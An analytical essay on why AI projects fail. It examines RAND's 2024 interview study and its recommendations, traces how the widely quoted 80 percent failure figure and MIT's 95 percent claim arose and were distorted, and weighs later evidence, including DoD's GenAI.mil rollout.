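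RAND recommends that academics form partnerships with government to overcome the barriers to collecting data, and that universities expand doctoral programs in data science for practitioners. The partnerships would address a real shortage because government agencies hold large amounts of real-world data, although the 2019 RAND study found that DoD struggled to find and combine its own data. The doctoral programs would presumably bring in people who know what working organizations need. Neither recommendation would do much about publication incentives unless universities also changed how they hire and promote.

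### Advice for companies

The report gives five recommendations to industry, and most of them answer one of the causes directly.

| Cause of failure | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood problem | Make sure technical staff understand the project's purpose and context |
| Shifting priorities (part of the leadership category) | Choose enduring problems |
| Missing data | No separate one; investment in infrastructure comes closest |
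| Technology for its own sake | Focus on the problem, not the technology |
| Weak infrastructure | Invest in infrastructure |
| Problem too hard for AI | Understand AI's limitations |

The reasoning behind the first recommendation is that misunderstandings about a project's purpose are the most common reason for failure, so technical staff should talk to the business side often and openly. An organization can start doing this at once and at little cost. The third, to focus on the problem, costs just as little but is harder to enforce, because engineers who want experience with a fashionable technique still have a career reason to use it.

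The study's most specific recommendation is that leaders should be ready to commit each product team to one problem for at least a year. A team that has to switch after four months may have done all of the data cleaning and none of the useful modeling. Before committing, leaders also have to ask whether they will still care about the problem in a year, because if they won't, the project probably isn't worth starting.

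Committing to a problem for a year is risky because AI may turn out to be unable to solve it. RAND's fifth recommendation, that technical experts assess a project's feasibility before it begins, should rule out some of the hopeless projects. The commitment is also to a problem, not a method, so a team that finds that a few rules work better than machine learning can switch to the rules. But the report's public summaries include no measurement to support the one-year figure, which is best read as a rule of thumb from experienced people.

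RAND argues that spending on infrastructure up front shortens later projects and yields more high-quality data. That makes sense for a company that plans to build many models. A company that needs only one may be better off buying a product from someone who already has the infrastructure, or not using AI.

Oddly, the table lists data problems among the five causes but has no separate item on them in the advice to companies. Better infrastructure will help a shop start recording what its customers see. But it won't help its managers predict which records they will need in three years, which was the harder part of the click-log example.

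### What 65 interviews can support

Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* objects that the study's sample is small and that most interviewees were non-managerial engineers, so the results may lean towards blaming leaders. The second objection is more serious, because interviewing another 500 engineers would have enlarged the sample without removing the bias. RAND also needed to interview the managers of the same projects, who might have complained that engineers never explained what data they needed or spent months perfecting a model nobody had asked for.

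The study also relied on memory and opinion, without project records such as plans, budgets and emails. People recalling a failed project already know how it ended, so an unclear instruction that seemed harmless at the time may now look like the obvious cause. Accounts of failure also can't show how often successful projects had the same faults. If most leaders describe problems badly, then most successful projects also began with a bad description, and something else must explain why they succeeded.

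Other research partly answers these objections. McClure and Gerdau cite a survey in which 91 percent of data leaders at large companies named culture and change management as the main obstacle to becoming data-driven, and only 9 percent named technology. The respondents were leaders, so engineers' resentment of their bosses can't explain the result, although data leaders may have their own reasons to blame the rest of the company. When the research firm S&P Global compared organizations with different failure rates, those with above-average rates were more likely to report failures of communication and targeting than of the technology.

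The personal blog IP Carrier raises a different doubt, noting that nearly all of RAND's causes are familiar from ordinary computing projects. Companies misunderstood what they needed from software long before they bought AI. If AI projects fail more often than other software projects, these shared causes can explain the difference only if they are worse in AI. They may well be, since a vague request does more damage when a model turns it into a precise target. Otherwise the explanation must be specific to AI, mainly its need for suitable data and the difficulty of knowing in advance whether a model can do the job.

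Watching projects as they happen would avoid several of these weaknesses. Arvind Karunakaran, Luca Vendraminelli and Devesh Narayanan followed software developers and their AI projects at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. In an account from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Karunakaran traces the trouble to the earliest dealings between developers and other employees. That fits RAND's finding about misunderstood problems, and the researchers were there before anyone knew which projects would fail. But they studied only one company, so RAND's interviews remain the better guide to the variety of ways projects go wrong.

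## How the 80 percent figure spread, and whether the findings still hold

RAND's 2024 report states near the beginning that "by some estimates" more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for information technology projects without AI, but it did not measure the failure rate itself. Its table of contents lists interview findings, recommendations and the questions for both groups of interviewees, but no count of projects. The interviews could not have produced a failure rate, because the team asked engineers why projects fail, and an engineer who has seen ten failures may have seen two successes or 50.

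### Where the figure came from

The estimate probably came from a newsletter column in the business magazine Fortune. In *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, Kahn (2022) wrote that business leaders in recent surveys put the failure rate between 83 and 92 percent. That range fits RAND's wording, and a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* complained that the source RAND cites is "just some op-ed piece". Kahn does not name the surveys, define failure or say how many leaders answered.

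The column is mainly about Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and charges customers nothing if they see no benefit within 30 days. A company with that offer gains if people believe most other AI projects fail. The figure could still be about right, but readers have no way to check it.

Kahn doesn't compare AI projects with other computing projects, so "twice the rate" must have another source. The comparison was already circulating three months before RAND's report came out. *Why Do AI Projects Fail?* (Moore, 2024) credited "GartnerHBR" with an estimate that up to 85 percent of AI projects fail, "double the rate for software".

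Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* tentatively traces the 85 percent figure to a 2018 press release in which Gartner, a research firm, predicted that through 2022, "85 percent of AI projects will deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. This was a forecast, and a project with erroneous outcomes has not necessarily failed. A bank's model may wrongly reject some good borrowers and still make the bank money for years. If the bank cancels a model during testing, the project has failed without delivering any outcomes.

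### How articles changed the figures

ITPro accurately described the estimate as "research cited by RAND", but TechRepublic's *Generative AI Projects Fail Amid High Costs and Risks* reported that RAND's research "found" it. Tom's Hardware also credited RAND and changed the comparison, saying that AI projects failed at twice the rate of "non-AI technology-related startups". A startup is a whole company, while a project may be six months' work for one team. The reader who complained about the op-ed put the failure rate of startups at 75 to 90 percent, and twice that rate would be more than 100 percent.

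TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* adds in its headline that most AI projects fail within 12 months. This may be a garbled version of RAND's advice to commit a team to one problem for at least a year. TechRadar also credits RAND with finding that 84 percent of business leaders expect AI to significantly affect their organization, while only 14 percent of organizations feel fully ready for it. RAND interviewed engineers and data scientists, so those numbers must come from someone else's survey.

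By coincidence, 84 percent is also the share of RAND's industry interviewees, apparently 42 of 50, who mainly blamed leadership for AI project failures. Vyborov (2025) uses the number as a failure rate in the title, *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, but in the text as the share of failures that leaders cause. The article ends by contrasting "the 84% who fail" with the 10 percent who succeed, which leaves 6 percent unaccounted for.

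The share of engineers who blame leadership can differ widely from the share of failures that leadership caused. Suppose each of the 50 engineers had seen ten projects fail, 500 in all. If the 42 engineers (84 percent) who blame leadership each traced six of their ten failures to it, and the other eight each traced one, leaders would have caused 260 of the 500 failures, or 52 percent. With other assumptions the share could be above 84 percent, and the interviews can't show which is right.

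Another claim is that RAND studied 2,400 AI projects and found that 19.7 percent succeeded. The 2024 report can't be the source, since it is a 20-page interview study with no sample of projects. The implied failure rate is 80.3 percent, so the claim looks like the old 80 percent estimate with a decimal place and a sample size added.

### What MIT's 95 percent counts

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) gave a higher figure in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA, where they wrote that 95 percent of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They reported results separately for general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and for tools designed for a particular task.

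| Share of organizations that | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95 percent includes every organization that did not successfully implement a task-specific tool. Out of 100 organizations, 40 never investigated one, 40 investigated but did not run a pilot, and only 15 ran a pilot that did not succeed. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, pointed out that about a quarter of the organizations that tried such a tool succeeded. For general chatbots, the share was about four-fifths.

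A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. This definition was demanding, since a tool that saved a little money every month might not qualify. It was also subjective, since one enthusiastic manager might be enough for a tool to count.

Challapally and colleagues largely discount the chatbots because these tools mainly make individuals more productive and do less for company profits. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours objects that a faster van speeds up only one driver, but the company still benefits from faster deliveries. His objection is fair as long as the company uses the time saved, but if the driver finishes an hour early and has nothing else to deliver, profits stay the same.

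The sample is another weakness. Challapally and colleagues call the figures "directionally accurate" and note that they come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting. If the base is the 52 organizations, 5 percent is about three of them. The report also puts sales and marketing at 50 percent of AI budgets in one place and about 70 percent in another. The report is reasonable evidence that few companies had got far with task-specific tools by mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to how often AI projects fail.

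### Stronger evidence from 2026

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. They told some of the firms how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, which prompted those firms to look for uses in more parts of the business. The informed firms found 44 percent more uses than the others, completed 12 percent more tasks, and were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Because the researchers decided which firms received the information, the results are much better evidence of cause and effect than a survey in which successful firms may be keener on AI.

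The typical startup may have gained much less than the revenue figure suggests, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. If nine out of ten firms earned $100,000 with or without the information, and the other went from $100,000 to $1 million, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high even though most firms gained nothing.

Kim, Kim and Koning call the difficulty of finding where AI creates value the "mapping problem". It resembles the most common cause of failure in RAND's interviews, which was a poorly understood problem, and the experiment is good evidence that it matters. But the startups began with a technology and looked for places to use it, which RAND warns against. The experiment's results and RAND's advice can both be right if a wide search is a good way to choose a problem but a bad way to run the project afterwards. Startups also have fewer old systems and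 managers than the Pentagon, so a large organization might find just as many uses but put fewer of them into practice.

Surveys of established companies show smaller gains. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found labor productivity gains that varied by sector. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* puts the average reported gain at 1.8 percent in 2025, with 3.0 percent expected in 2026. If 95 percent of those firms had gained nothing in 2025, the other 5 percent would have needed to gain 36 percent on average to produce the 1.8 percent figure. The executives may be overstating the gains from their own investments, but "zero return" for nearly every firm seems unlikely.

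The 80 percent estimate remains unconfirmed, because none of this gives a failure rate for projects. A firm can abandon four projects and still become more productive because of the fifth.

### Which causes generative AI eases

Most of RAND's examples involve models that a company trains on its own data. A generative model is already trained, so a law firm can use one to summarize contracts without first collecting and labeling thousands of them. This removes much of the data problem, except when the answer depends on something only the organization could have recorded. For example, the online shop in RAND's report still couldn't use a generative model to find out which items its customers ignored.

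A lawyer in the MIT study preferred ChatGPT for first drafts, even though her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. For sensitive contracts, she wanted a system that remembered clients' preferences and learned from her edits, which ChatGPT did not do. Chatbots' memory has since improved, but a law firm still has to decide what a chatbot may store about one client and whether it may use that information in work for another.

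The cause of failure that has changed most is attempting problems that are too hard for AI. Models can now do many tasks, especially in programming, that an expert could reasonably have called impossible when RAND did its interviews. RAND's advice to have experts judge feasibility before a project begins is still sensible, but those judgments now go out of date faster. A team that rejected an idea as infeasible in 2024 should probably test it again.

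Generative AI helps less with infrastructure. A company can rent a model instead of running its own, but someone still has to connect it to the company's records and control what it may read or change. The temptation to use technology for its own sake may be stronger, because impressive demonstrations are easy to produce. A chief information officer told Challapally and colleagues about seeing dozens of demonstrations that year and said "maybe one or two are genuinely useful".

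A better model does not fix a badly chosen goal either. Kahn's column gives Sengupta's example of a model that predicts which sales prospects will become customers. Suppose it picks 50 prospects and 40 of them buy, or 80 percent. A less cautious model picks 400 and 120 buy, which is only 30 percent but three times as many sales. A company that rewards the higher percentage will choose the first model. If it then trains the next version only on the few who bought, the pool of customers may keep shrinking.

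Sometimes a tool doesn't fit the work even when the goal is clear. The Stanford HAI account of a fashion company compares two projects by the same team. The first, which succeeded, helped about ten specialists distribute products. They reported to one boss, did much the same task and saw it as central to their jobs. The second, which failed, was meant to raise the ratio of sales to payroll costs in stores. It involved nearly 200 store managers, who ran different kinds of stores, reported to different people and often considered the ratio peripheral to their work.

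The team was the same and the success came first, so neither different staff nor growing experience can explain the result. A stronger model might have handled the differences between stores better, but it would not have given the managers a reason to help. This kind of reluctance does not clearly fit any of RAND's five causes, perhaps because RAND interviewed people who built AI systems and did not have to use them. In the MIT study, unwillingness to adopt new tools was the highest-rated barrier.

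### GenAI.mil and the difference between use and success

DoD, which commissioned RAND's study, has since offered generative AI to most of its workforce, about three million people. GenAI.mil, an internal site that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and by February 2026 DoD reported more than a million users. For simple tasks, the site removes two of the obstacles in RAND's report, because an office that uses it doesn't need its own training data or computers to run a model.

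The number of users shows how many people have tried the site, and someone who logged in once may count as much as someone who uses it every day. It is also weak evidence that DoD has changed how it works. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and sometimes don't use it when their firm has.

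If a maintenance unit used a chatbot to write requests for spare parts, each request might take five minutes instead of 20, but the part would still take three weeks to arrive. The staff would save time and might be pleased with the tool, but the aircraft wouldn't fly any sooner. The chatbot could help shorten the wait by finding the missing part, but only if it had access to stock records. DoD might have to combine those records from several systems, which RAND's 2019 study found it struggled to do.

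The Maven Smart System is closer to what RAND meant by an AI project, because it is part of a particular military task. Central Command's use of Claude through Maven in a war shows that the system got past testing, but not whether officers made better decisions with it.

DoD could learn more about GenAI.mil by borrowing the design of the startup experiment. It could pick maintenance units at random, help them look for uses of the site, and compare how long aircraft wait for parts at those units and at others.
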